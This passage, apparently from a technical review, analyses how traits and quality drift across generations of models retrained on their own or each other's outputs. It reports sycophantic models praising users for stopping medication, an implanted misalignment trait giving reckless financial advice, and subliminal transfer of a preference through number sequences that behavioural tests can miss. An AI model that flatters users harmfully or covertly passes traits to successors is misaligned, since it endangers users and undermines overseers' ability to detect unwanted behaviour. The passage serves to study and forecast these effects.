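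To explain the decline, Yoon and colleagues borrowed a model of selective breeding from genetics. The trait was the amount of fine detail in a picture, measured from its high spatial frequencies. They treated the guidance scale as if it let only some pictures "reproduce": the 5% with the most detail at a scale of 7.5, about half of them with a slight preference for detail at 2.5, and a group from the less detailed end at 1. (Loops that really do select their outputs work differently, because a person or a scoring model makes the choice.) In breeding, the average trait changes by

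heritability × (average of the selected parents − average of all parents)

where heritability is the fraction of the trait's variance that offspring can inherit. The researchers proved that in their model the variance settles down while the average keeps moving by a constant amount per generation. In terms of the bias formula, this is a steady b with no fresh data.

The predicted averages closely followed the measured ones for all three settings over six generations, including the buildup of detail at high guidance and its loss at low guidance. But Yoon and colleagues chose the selected fractions separately for each setting instead of deriving them from the first generation. They also judged the fit from a plot and reported no numerical error. The result shows that a breeding model can describe the drift, but not that the model can forecast it.

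Under their equations, with the values they used for a scale of 7.5, the trait rises by 0.025 in the first generation, 0.064 in the second and about 0.07 in each one after that. Selection has little effect at first because the original pictures vary little in the inheritable part of the trait. A developer who extrapolated from the first generation would therefore underestimate the later drift by almost a factor of three.

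Adding real pictures helped less than the bias formula suggests. If 90% of the data are real, the offset should end at b/0.9, which is 11% above its first-generation value. The researchers' quality measure is a squared distance, so it should rise by about 23%, but it doubled within six generations. One possible reason is that a fine-tuned network does not blend real and generated pictures in proportion to their numbers, contrary to the formula's assumption. Quality also declined when the researchers accumulated all earlier pictures.

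Even the best scale for Pokémon, 2.5, only delayed the damage. In the breeding model, it still adds about 0.02 to the trait per generation, so twelve generations at 2.5 change the trait about as much as four at 7.5. When Yoon and colleagues extended the loop to twelve generations, the pictures at 2.5 deteriorated, with the same kind of excess detail.

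## Traits and language structure in lineages of retrained language models

No formula like b/r exists for a trait such as sycophancy, so a developer has to measure how the trait passes from one model to the next. Three studies from 2026 measured this over many generations, for implanted personalities, a preference for owls, and sentence structure. None included a forecast of the last generation from the first, but their published scores show how well one would have worked.

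### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits: superstitious optimism, a mystical tone, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, or misalignment, which in their examples meant reckless financial advice. They fine-tuned a first model on a few example answers that showed the trait, had it answer ordinary requests for advice, and trained the next model on those answers. GPT-4o-mini scored every model's answers to twelve questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. A lineage counted as amplifying if any model from generation four onwards had a trait score at least 15 points above the first model's.

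In restarting loops, traits mostly held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, the mystical tone stayed roughly constant, and in a longer test it lasted for at least twenty generations. When the researchers trained on free-form documents instead of answers, only 12 of 270 lineages amplified, so forecasting no amplification for every lineage would have been right 96% of the time. The definition of amplification as a 15-point gain raises that figure slightly, because a lineage whose first model scored above 85 could not gain that much.

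It is much harder to forecast which lineages a trait will grow in. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had 24 examples and each generation wrote 30 or 40 answers. With 26 examples, it fell almost to zero by generation six. Two more examples should make the trait stronger, if anything, so the reversal looks more like chance than an effect of the examples.

The researchers tested this by repeating settings in which a trait had grown. They kept the same first model and changed only the random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance choices in sampling and training. In one case of superstitious optimism, none of ten repeats grew, and in one case of sycophancy, five of ten did. They also tried retraining the first model. Across all the settings they repeated, the numbers of lineages that amplified were:

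| Trait | Same first model | Retrained first model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarting loop | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing loop | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Mystical tone | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

A developer who had watched one optimistic lineage grow would have forecast growth for the next and been wrong in all twenty cases. When each model learns from only 30 or 40 answers, even a complete record of one lineage is a single draw from a very wide distribution of outcomes.

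Hopelessness grew more reliably, but its lineages split into two groups, as positivity did in some text chains. The score reached 83 to 99 in some settings and fell back to the base model's level of 2 to 5 in neighbouring ones, so a forecast of the average would describe neither group.

The near-total failure in the last column has a simpler cause, which is how steeply the first model's hopelessness score rose with the number of examples. The score passed 5 with 14 examples, 40 with 16, and 80 with 18. A retrained model that saw the same number of examples therefore often failed to pick up the trait at all, which left nothing to amplify. These runs are good evidence that the trait rarely appears by itself, but we can learn little from them about what happens once a model has it.

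The trait score also omits coherence. By the last generations, one lineage scored close to the maximum for optimism, but its answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis. Hopeless models repeated "I'm sorry" over and over. Sycophantic models, by contrast, stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication. An incoherent model and a fluent one with the same score will train very different successors, so a developer should at least add coherence to the state.

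These results do not contradict Ren and colleagues' theory that a model's own preferences must grow stronger, because most of the traits were implanted and the base model had little of them.

### Growth that the first generation misses

When preference training ran in a continuing loop, by contrast, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. This growth occurred across a wide range of training settings, so it depended much less on chance than the growth in restarting loops.

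The early models in these lineages scored almost the same as the initial model. A developer who compared the first two scores would have forecast no change, but some of the lineages later reached an extreme.

This can happen because the latest model writes the preferred answers and the initial model writes the rejected ones, so each round widens whatever difference already exists between the two. The training method penalises moving away from a reference model, but the reference is the model that starts the round. The penalty therefore resets to zero each round and doesn't hold the lineage near its original behaviour.

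Suppose 0.25% of the initial model's answers show a trait and every round multiplies the odds of showing it by 2.7. The share is 0.7% after one round, 5% after three, 50% after six and 95% after nine. Adding the first round's increase nine times would forecast only 4% after nine rounds. Multiplying the odds gives the right forecast, but a developer would need about 4,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the first increase. It may take less computation to calculate the probability each model assigns to a fixed set of answers that show the trait, and these probabilities can change before the sampled answers do. Roe and colleagues did not test whether the odds in their lineages grew at a constant rate.

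In the restarting version of this loop, traits mostly did not grow. The one exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large data set, where the score rose, but only until the second generation.

Carrying over the weights was not enough to make traits grow. No trait amplified when the researchers trained several continuing lineages on the models' own documents, and hopelessness grew slightly less often in continuing loops than in restarting ones. Traits grew reliably only when the weights carried over and the training also pushed each model away from an earlier one. They still grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the initial model.

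The main preference experiments used a single model with 4 billion parameters and at most a few hundred answer pairs per round. Some other experiments used a model with 70 billion parameters, but their data sets were also tiny by commercial standards. With larger data sets, chance should matter less in restarting loops. Whether the growth in continuing loops would be as strong is unknown.

### How numbers can carry a preference

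A trait can also pass between models through text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote number sequences, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's activations (the internal values it computes as it reads and writes). They calculated the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher, the model that writes the student's training data. When they removed this shift from the teacher, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the shift directly instead of giving the instruction, the student still picked up the preference.

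The shift that corresponds to the teacher's animal preference also affects which numbers it writes, in ways specific to that model. A student that starts from the same weights as the teacher can imitate those numbers better by learning a similar shift, which also affects what the student says about animals. In a different model, the same preference corresponds to a different shift, so training on the numbers transfers the preference much less effectively.

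Students learned the shift even when their behaviour did not change, and they learned random shifts as well as meaningful ones. A preference for peacocks did not show after two passes through the data but did after ten. This matters for forecasting because a behavioural test of one generation can miss a shift that the next generation will inherit.

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning when they trained a small set of added weights, known as a low-rank adapter, but not when they trained the whole model. The owl lineages were also trained with adapters, so their results may not apply when developers retrain every weight.

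### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo and colleagues ran three lineages of their number-sequence loop to generation ten. They gave every model twenty questions that invited it to choose an animal, asked each question three times, and counted the answers that named an owl. The teacher, which is the first model in each lineage, named an owl every time, while the original model never did in 300 answers.

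In generation one, 55.6% of answers named an owl, and by generation ten, 21.1% did. A developer with only the first step would estimate retention at 0.556 and raise it to the tenth power:

| Forecast | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention of 0.556 in every generation | 56% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Retention of 0.86 after generation 1 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Observed | 56% | 30% | 21% |

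The first forecast is too low by a factor of about 75. The teacher trained on text about owls, while every later model trained on numbers, so the first step followed a different rule from the rest, and the loop starts with generation one.

Retention averaged 0.86 between generations one and five. This figure gives a much better forecast, but it takes five generations to measure and is still too low, because retention rose to an average of 0.93 between generations five and ten.

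Measuring only the step from generation one to generation two would have been too imprecise. If 180 answers from each generation gave an estimate of 0.86, its 95% interval would run from about 0.69 to 1.03. The forecast for generation ten could then range from 2% to no decline. The real uncertainty is larger because answers to the same question tend to be alike.

The activations faded more slowly. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model had shifted from the original in the direction that separated the teachers from it. To keep the test independent, they took this direction from the teachers of the other two lineages. In one of the later layers, the shift was about three quarters of the teacher's at generation one and 57.5% at generation ten. It closely followed a power law:

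shift at generation k = shift at generation 1 × k^(−0.11)

When the researchers fitted this curve to the first seven generations, it predicted each of the next three to within 0.2 percentage points. Under a power law, each doubling of the generation number costs the same fraction, here about 7%. Retention therefore rises, from 92.7% between the first two generations to 98.8% between the last two. A developer who measured the first of these steps perfectly and assumed that retention was constant would still be far off:

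| Generation | Forecast with constant retention | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 69% |
| 10 | 37% | 58% |
| 30 | 8% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 45% |

The measurements cover only the first ten generations, and the power law may not hold beyond them. Retention probably rises because the shift has several parts that fade at different rates, so the slowest-fading parts make up a growing share of what is left. Earlier, a score that combined two traits behaved the same way.

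The behavioural data are too noisy to show where the decline ends. Vo and colleagues fitted one curve that falls to zero and another that levels off at 23%. The curves are close at generation ten (22% and 25%) but far apart at generation 30 (3% and 23%). The second curve scored slightly better on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, but that criterion treats the ten points as independent, even though each model had learned from the one before.

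### When behaviour and activations disagree

All these figures come from tests with Qwen's default system prompt, the instructions placed before a user's question. When the researchers left that prompt empty, only 2 of 180 answers named an owl at generation one, and none did at generation ten. The teachers still named owls in 80% of their answers.

The activations of the generation-ten models were still shifted towards the teachers' on every question, although a developer who had tested the models only with an empty system prompt would have concluded that the preference disappeared almost immediately. The researchers then added the shift of a generation-ten model to the original model, with the system prompt still empty. At the highest strength they reported, 19% of the answers named an owl. Each model in the loop had written its numbers under the default prompt, so developers should measure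 retention under that prompt.

Activations can also be misleading. In a fourth lineage, the preference failed to reach the first student, but under the default prompt the activations still showed 15% to 18% of the teacher's shift in every generation the researchers checked. When the researchers added a student's shift to the original model, it mentioned an owl once in 720 answers. They also needed the teachers to find the right direction, and a developer looking for an unknown trait would not have those teachers.

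### Teachers with the same score and different students

The fourth lineage failed because its teacher wrote mostly words when asked for numbers, and the filter removed those answers. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed. All eight named an owl in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% (444 of 30,000) to 96.5%.

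To test whether the amount of data was responsible, the researchers trained students on random sets of 444 sequences from a good teacher. On an older set of questions, where the original model named an owl in 2.5% of answers, these students did so in 3.9%, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all the teacher's usable sequences. The owl score alone is therefore not enough to predict the next student's score, and a developer should also count the usable data. This takes little compute, because 300 sample sequences gave nearly the same usable share as all 30,000 and did not require training a student.

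A teacher's owl score and the amount of training data are not enough, even together, to predict how often a student will name an owl. In another test, students trained on 4,467 sequences from the good teacher named an owl in 15% of answers. A teacher with a larger adapter also had a perfect owl score, but a student trained on the same number of its sequences named an owl in one of 60 answers.

The researchers chose two of the three main teachers because most of their sequences were usable. The fall to 21% therefore comes from lineages in which the preference had a good chance of surviving. Two of the eight teachers had a usable share below 3%. If a quarter of all lineages lost the preference immediately and the rest behaved like these three, the average at generation ten would be 16%.

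### Sentence structure that improves before it deteriorates

In the owl lineages, the first step at least had the same sign as the long-run drift, but Guo and colleagues found a case where it did not. They ran restarting loops with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, in which each model wrote 50,000 passages for the next, and repeated every condition with five random seeds.

One measure was compositionality, which is how far sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. In a highly compositional text, for example, two sentences about someone giving a present would name the giver, the present and the recipient in the same order. The score is the correlation, across many sentence pairs, between how much the two sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in structure.

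The table shows forecasts for LLaMA-2 that assume the first generation's change repeats ten times. COGS is a separate test of whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words. The Zipf exponent describes how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest.

| Measure | Start | Generation 1 | Forecast for generation 10 | Actual generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
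| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| COGS accuracy | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Regular English verb forms | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Zipf exponent | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Different words in use | 28,412 | 26,831 | 12,602 | 14,209 |

The last three measures moved in one direction throughout, and even this crude forecast came within about 12% of the outcome. Models increasingly wrote forms such as "wringed" for "wrung", and the vocabulary halved. But compositionality rose to 0.47 by generation three, then fell to 0.44 by generation five and 0.31 by generation ten. COGS accuracy followed the same pattern.

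More runs would not have corrected the forecast, because the average rise of 0.02 at generation one was real. By generation ten, the five runs had compositionality scores between 0.29 and 0.33. If the scores varied about as much at generation one, the rise was between two and three times its standard error, which would have given a developer good reason to think it was real.

The changes in the score show that something is missing from the state. The average score was 0.43 at generation one and then rose, but it was 0.44 at generation five and then fell. A fixed rule that uses only the average score could produce both changes only if its output changed very abruptly between those two values. Under a smooth rule in which a higher score always leads to a higher next score, the score could never reverse direction.

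Variety is a good candidate for the missing variable. Between generations one and five, the vocabulary shrank from 26,831 words to 19,863, and a measure of the variety of meanings started to fall. To test this in a single generation, a developer could train models on texts with the same compositionality but different amounts of variety, and see whether the models trained on less varied texts lose structure. Guo and colleagues did not run this experiment.

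One of several controls tested whether the early rise in compositionality came from models cleaning up irregular human text. It started from an artificial corpus with perfectly regular grammar. Compositionality still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54 at generation three, before falling to 0.33. Clean-up is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise seen with human text, but it could explain part of it, because the increase was only a third as large with the artificial corpus.

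Keeping a random 70% of passages made almost no difference, with a final score of 0.33. Keeping the 70% that a larger model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions gave a final score of 0.48. After one generation, the score was 0.44 with this quality filter and 0.43 without it. The difference was still not significant at generation three, so an early comparison would have missed most of the filter's benefit. The result was almost the same when a model from another family rated the passages.

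Mistral-7B also peaked at generation three and declined afterwards. The peak came at generation two when sampling was less random and at generation four when it was more random. With 5,000 passages per generation instead of 50,000, it came at generation one or two. If this pattern continues, the early trend would be misleading for more generations with larger data sets. A developer could see the reversal sooner by running a loop with little data, as long as the smaller data set does not also change where the loop ends.

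Compositionality was still falling by about 0.02 per generation at generation ten in the five runs reported by Guo and colleagues. They describe the state at that point as an attractor because the runs had ended close together, but runs that follow the same path stay close together even while they are still changing.

An overall score also hides large differences between kinds of sentence. Guo and colleagues divided 50 grammatical constructions into four groups by frequency. By generation ten, the rarest group kept 32% of its original variety and the most common group kept 88%, or average losses of 11% and 1.3% per generation. Rhetorical questions had largely disappeared by about generation three, while simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted to the end. They tested these constructions only in English and only with 7-billion-parameter models.

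### Social bias and general quality

Models can become more biased even when their general quality does not decline. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own political writing, and its right-leaning bias grew over the generations. Three methods for limiting model collapse did not stop this. The researchers also found that the bias and the collapse were associated with different sets of neurons. A developer therefore cannot forecast political bias from the rate at which quality declines.

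*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar result for a test in which models identify people's occupations from their biographies. The test's equal-opportunity gap measures how much a model's success depends on the person's gender. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 in models trained repeatedly on human text, but it was roughly 14 to 20 in models trained on synthetic text and generally rose over the generations. This happened before scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell significantly.

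These findings seem to conflict with the finding that traits rarely grow in restarting loops. One possible reason is that the models already had these biases, whereas Roe and colleagues implanted theirs. The studies also used different models, data and measures, so we can't tell which difference matters.

### Successive models that companies released

Developers might hope to forecast the next commercial model from the last two. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive releases from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions each. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one release to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected by chance, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse.

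Their published scores allow a simple check of one-step forecasts. Each combination of model family and test gives two successive changes, for 20 pairs in all. The second change had the same sign as the first in only 9 of them. For example, Qwen's score on a test of social bias rose from 40.7% to 65.0%, then fell to 43.0%. Assuming that the first change would repeat gives an average error of 11.5 points for the third release, compared with 8.6 points for assuming no further change.

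These families are not controlled loops, because the companies changed the training data, the methods and sometimes the size of the model between releases, so the rule changed each time. Measurement error also makes reversals more common. If a middle score is too high by chance, the first change looks too positive and the second too negative. With three scores that differ only by chance, the two changes would have the same sign a third of the time.

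Other comparisons also show uneven change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that question format influenced moral judgments most in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that the effect did not decline steadily in newer ones. It also reports that one component of a model's bias halved within seven weeks, although the recorded model name stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A developer who takes measurements through a company's online service may therefore be comparing two different models without knowing it.

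Public collections of models offer a better record of which models descend from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, including many that users had fine-tuned from an earlier model. The fine-tuned models were listed with far fewer languages than their parents, and the lists drifted strongly towards English. Counts of such changes could fill a transition matrix for real lineages. But the lists record the languages that uploaders chose to support, so a forecast based on them would hold only if demand for English-language models stayed the same.

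## Loops that select or score their own output

Developers usually train on only some of a model's outputs. They often generate several answers to each request and train the next model on the one that a person or a scoring model prefers. This selection makes drift harder to forecast, because whether an output is kept depends on the alternatives it is compared with. A joke that beats most of an early model's jokes may lose to most of a later model's, even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

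### Three outputs and a judge

Suppose a model answers a request with one of three outputs, A, B or C. For each training example it draws two outputs at random and a judge keeps one. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. If the next model learns the resulting shares exactly, then

next A = A × (A + 1.1B + 1.2C)

next B = B × (0.9A + B + 1.1C)

next C = C × (0.8A + 0.9B + C)

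where the letters stand for the present shares. (The 1.1 is twice 55%, because either of the two draws could be the stronger output.) Starting with very little A gives:

| Generation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 9.8% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| 20 | 21.8% | 32.7% | 45.6% |
| 30 | 54.0% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 92.8% | 6.9% | 0.3% |

A's small advantage compounds until A replaces almost everything else. B's share grows until generation 24 because B mostly competes against C, then shrinks because it mostly competes against A. A developer who measured one generation would see B growing and wrongly predict that its share would increase in the long run.

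A transition matrix doesn't help predict the end state. The developer could treat the first draw as the present state and the winner as the next one. In the first generation, an A then turns into a C with probability 0.9 (C's present share) × 40%, or 36%. Solving the full matrix gives a stationary distribution of 1% A, 11% B and 88% C, almost the opposite of the true end state. The matrix describes the first generation perfectly, but it keeps using 0.9 for C's share, which changes every generation.

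The rule for all three shares together stays fixed, and its only unknowns are the three win rates. The developer can measure these without training a model, by showing the judge pairs of outputs. But the end state depends only on which output wins more often. If A beat B only 51% of the time, A would still take over, though more slowly, and at 49% B would take over instead. Distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 20,000 comparisons.

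The example also assumes unlimited data. If A appears only once in a large training set, it has about a 70% chance of disappearing before its advantage can take effect.

### Whether a loop settles

With only A and B, A's share x follows

next x = x + 0.1x(1 − x)

This rule has two fixed points, at 0 and 1. At 0 the rule's slope is 1.1, so a small share of A grows by about 10% per generation and the loop moves away. At 1 the slope is 0.9, so the remaining distance shrinks by about 10% per generation and the loop settles there. In general, a loop settles at a fixed point if it starts close enough and the slope there is between −1 and 1. A negative slope makes the loop overshoot each time, and a slope below −1 makes the overshoots grow.

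*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data that later models learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps retraining on the results, it may reach a stable point, where retraining returns the same model. The paper gives a condition that guarantees retraining will settle at such a point from any starting model.

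The condition, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets it out, is

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how much the data can change when the model's parameters change, and γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss (the error that training minimises). The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change. When the condition holds, each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1, so all starting points lead to the same stable point.

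In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The model's parameter θ follows

next θ = μ + εθ

where μ is the part of the bias that would exist anyway. The stable point is μ/(1 − ε), the same formula as for a fitted line.

This guarantee seldom covers language models, because a neural network's loss generally doesn't curve upward everywhere. Selection can also break the condition. The two-output rule does so by stretching distances near x = 0, although its loop still settles at 1 from any positive start. Other loops that fail the condition may not settle. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives cases in which retraining by small gradient steps never reaches a stable point when ε is at least γ/β.

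Some loops have no stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this can happen when people act on a prediction only above some threshold. Suppose a developer adds jokes to the training data whenever fewer than half of a model's answers are funny, and removes them otherwise. If adding jokes leads to 70% funny answers and removing them leads to 30%, the share of funny answers alternates between 70% and 30% forever.

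Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model, either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to a unique stable point that is the worst possible model, judged on the data that results from deploying it.

### What curation converges to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the long run for a general version of the three-output loop. The model draws K outputs, and a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward, a number for how much users like that output. Each generation, the average of e^r rises by at least

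(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest value of e^r)

Improvement therefore depends on how varied the outputs are. If we score C, B and A as 0, 1 and 2 in the three-output example, the average score rises each generation by exactly 0.1 times the variance of the scores. The rise is 0.012 in the first generation, when nearly every output is a C, and 0.065 around generation 24. A first-generation measurement therefore understates the later speed by a factor of about five, much as it did for traits under continuing preference training.

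Ferbach and colleagues proved that the loop ends with only the highest-reward outputs, provided the first model sometimes produces them. Those outputs keep their original relative proportions. If two outputs tie for the highest reward and the first model writes one three times as often as the other, the last model will too. The end result therefore depends partly on the first model, unlike in a chain with a single stationary distribution.

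They tested the theory with a model that generates small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the object was. A developer who looked only at this scoring rule would not have expected the mix of objects to become more and more uneven, but it did, because the classifier is more confident about some kinds than others.

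Fresh human data can stop the takeover. If the human data keep the original shares of 1% A, 9% B and 90% C, the three-output loop gives:

| Fresh human share | A after one generation | A in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19% | 100% |
| 5% | 1.18% | 72% |
| 10% | 1.17% | 41% |
| 20% | 1.15% | 4% |

The first generations are nearly identical. The formula b/r, which treats the bias as constant, would put A at about 3% with 10% fresh data.

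Ferbach and colleagues proved that when users choose among K outputs, the loop stays within a fixed distance of the human data, whatever the rewards, if the human share of the training data is above (K − 1)/K. That is more than half when users choose between two outputs, and more than three quarters when they choose among four, as users of the image generator Midjourney do. A much smaller share is enough when preferences are weak, as the table shows. In their image experiment, with two thirds real data, the mix of objects stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

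All of this assumes that the judges choose honestly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that malicious choices disrupted the movement towards users' preferences, and that a limited amount of real data did not prevent this.

### An owner and a public who both choose

Companies filter training data, and the public then decides which outputs to share. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analysed a loop in which both select by the same rule as in Ferbach and colleagues' theory, but with different rewards. They found three possible end states:

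| Favourite outputs of owner and public | What survives |
|---|---|
| The same | The shared favourites |
| Partly the same | Only the favourites they share |
| Entirely different | The owner's favourites that the public likes best |

In each case the survivors keep their original proportions. Falahati and colleagues proved that when the favourites differ at all, the loop cannot simultaneously preserve what only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach an end state independent of the first model. A forecast for such a loop may therefore need the first model's whole distribution as well as the judges' preferences.

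The result for entirely different favourites depends on how the two selections combine. Suppose the next model trains on data that have passed through both the owner's and the public's selection, and each side chooses from a very large pool. Each generation then multiplies an output's share by a number proportional to e raised to the sum of its two rewards. If the owner gives three outputs rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, and the public gives them 0, 1.5 and 2, the middle output wins, although neither side ranks it first. A developer needs to know which outputs reach the next training set before applying the table.

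### Models that train on each other

Many companies' models write text and images that end up on the web, so a new model may learn from its competitors as well as its predecessor. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, derived the long run for linear regression models that share their synthetic data. The models' average estimates follow

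next estimates = P + Q × present estimates

where the matrices P and Q depend on how much private, public and synthetic data each model uses. If every eigenvalue of Q is smaller than 1 in size, the limit is (I − Q)⁻¹P, where I is the identity matrix. This is I/(1 − s) again, for several models at once.

They also trained pairs of language models, one on science questions and the other on school mathematics. With Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and when half of each update was the pair's own synthetic text, each model got better at the other's subject over fifteen generations. The science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's loss on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Without synthetic text, both losses rose. But the exchange also made the models more alike. The similarity of their answers to science prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 means identical.

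Models can converge without retraining. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had three models from different companies repeatedly read a shared pool of posts and add one-sentence predictions about Bitcoin. Over 60 steps, a measure of the distance between their average answers fell from about 20 to about 5. A developer forecasting any one of these models would have to include the others in the forecast's state, but a company usually can't see its competitors' training data.

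Selection makes the interaction between models harder to predict. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image models on each other's pictures. One model's curators preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool ones. Each model's training set had 8,000 pictures per round, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated pictures to the warm model's set. This made the warm model's final output warmer when at most 30% of its synthetic pictures came from the cool model, but less warm in a setting where more of them did.

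One reason is that curators can only choose from the candidates they are given. If many of these come from a model that tends to produce cool colours, adding more curated pictures also adds more cool-coloured ones. The extra curated data also reduces the share of real data, here from 50% to 40%.

Zhang and colleagues proved that two such models settle if each model's data respond weakly enough to changes in either model. A large enough share of real data ensures this. In their simple text-and-image example, curation lowers the score at the fixed point even though it pushes in the right direction. But the matrix for that loop has an eigenvalue of about −1.64, so the loop would swing further and further from the fixed point instead of settling there.

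A reversal can also happen in a loop that settles. Suppose extra curation adds one point of warmth and removes one point of brightness each generation, and the other model turns duller pictures into cooler ones. The changes relative to a loop without the extra curation follow

next warmth = 1 + 0.5 × warmth + 0.8 × brightness

next brightness = −1 + 0.5 × brightness

Warmth is up by 1 point after one generation and by 0.7 after two. By generation four it is down by 0.3, and it settles at −1.2. A developer who measured only warmth, and for only one generation, would get the sign of the long-run change wrong. Adding brightness to the state would correct the forecast.

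### Models that check their own answers

In self-improvement with a verifier, a model writes many answers, checks them itself, and trains on the ones it accepts. This can work if checking an answer is easier than writing one.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

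If the next model learns to match the accepted answers, the gap equals the next round's improvement, so a developer can forecast one round ahead without any training. Later rounds are much harder to forecast because the gap shrinks. For four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on school mathematics questions fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models took about as long as smaller ones. When the 7-billion-parameter model checked its answers by labelling them "correct" or "incorrect", the gap was nearly gone after one round.

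The first round can also overstate the improvement. The accuracy of the two smaller models rose by more than the gap because training had taught them to answer in the format the test required, which is a one-time gain.

Song and colleagues suggest that the gap may close because the models converge on wrong answers to some questions. A small example shows how. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. On 80% of the questions, its checks accept right answers twice as often as wrong ones, which doubles the odds of a right answer each round. On the other 20% the checks favour a wrong answer, and the odds halve:

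| Round | Overall accuracy | Gap before the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 points |
| 1 | 60% | 8 points |
| 2 | 68% | 5 points |
| 3 | 73% | 3 points |
| Long run | 80% | 0 |

A developer who saw only the first round would find that the overall odds of a right answer had risen by half and, by repeating that increase, would forecast 100%. The true limit is the share of questions on which the checks favour the right answer. Ten attempts at any question would almost certainly include a right answer at the start, but in the end a fifth of the questions never get one. Song and colleagues observed the same pattern in their models, where the chance of success within a few attempts rose over the rounds while the chance within many attempts fell.

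### Equations for the solver and the verifier

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to calculate the limit of self-improvement. They measured uncertainty, which is low when a model assigns high probability to an answer. The solver's uncertainty S is the average for single answers. The verifier's uncertainty V is the average for the best of 16 answers, which the model chooses by discarding those it scores badly and taking the least uncertain of the rest. Write G for the gap S − V. Over time,

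rate of change of S = −α(kG − b)

rate of change of V = −β(kG − b)

where α, β, k and b are constants to estimate. Since α is larger than β, the solver catches up and the gap shrinks towards b/k. Solving the equations gives

S(t) = S∞ + (S₀ − S∞) × e^(−k(α − β)t)

S∞ = S₀ − α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k)

Here S₀ and G₀ are the starting values and S∞ is the limit. Each epoch (one round of self-improvement) removes the same fraction of the remaining distance, as in the two-state chain.

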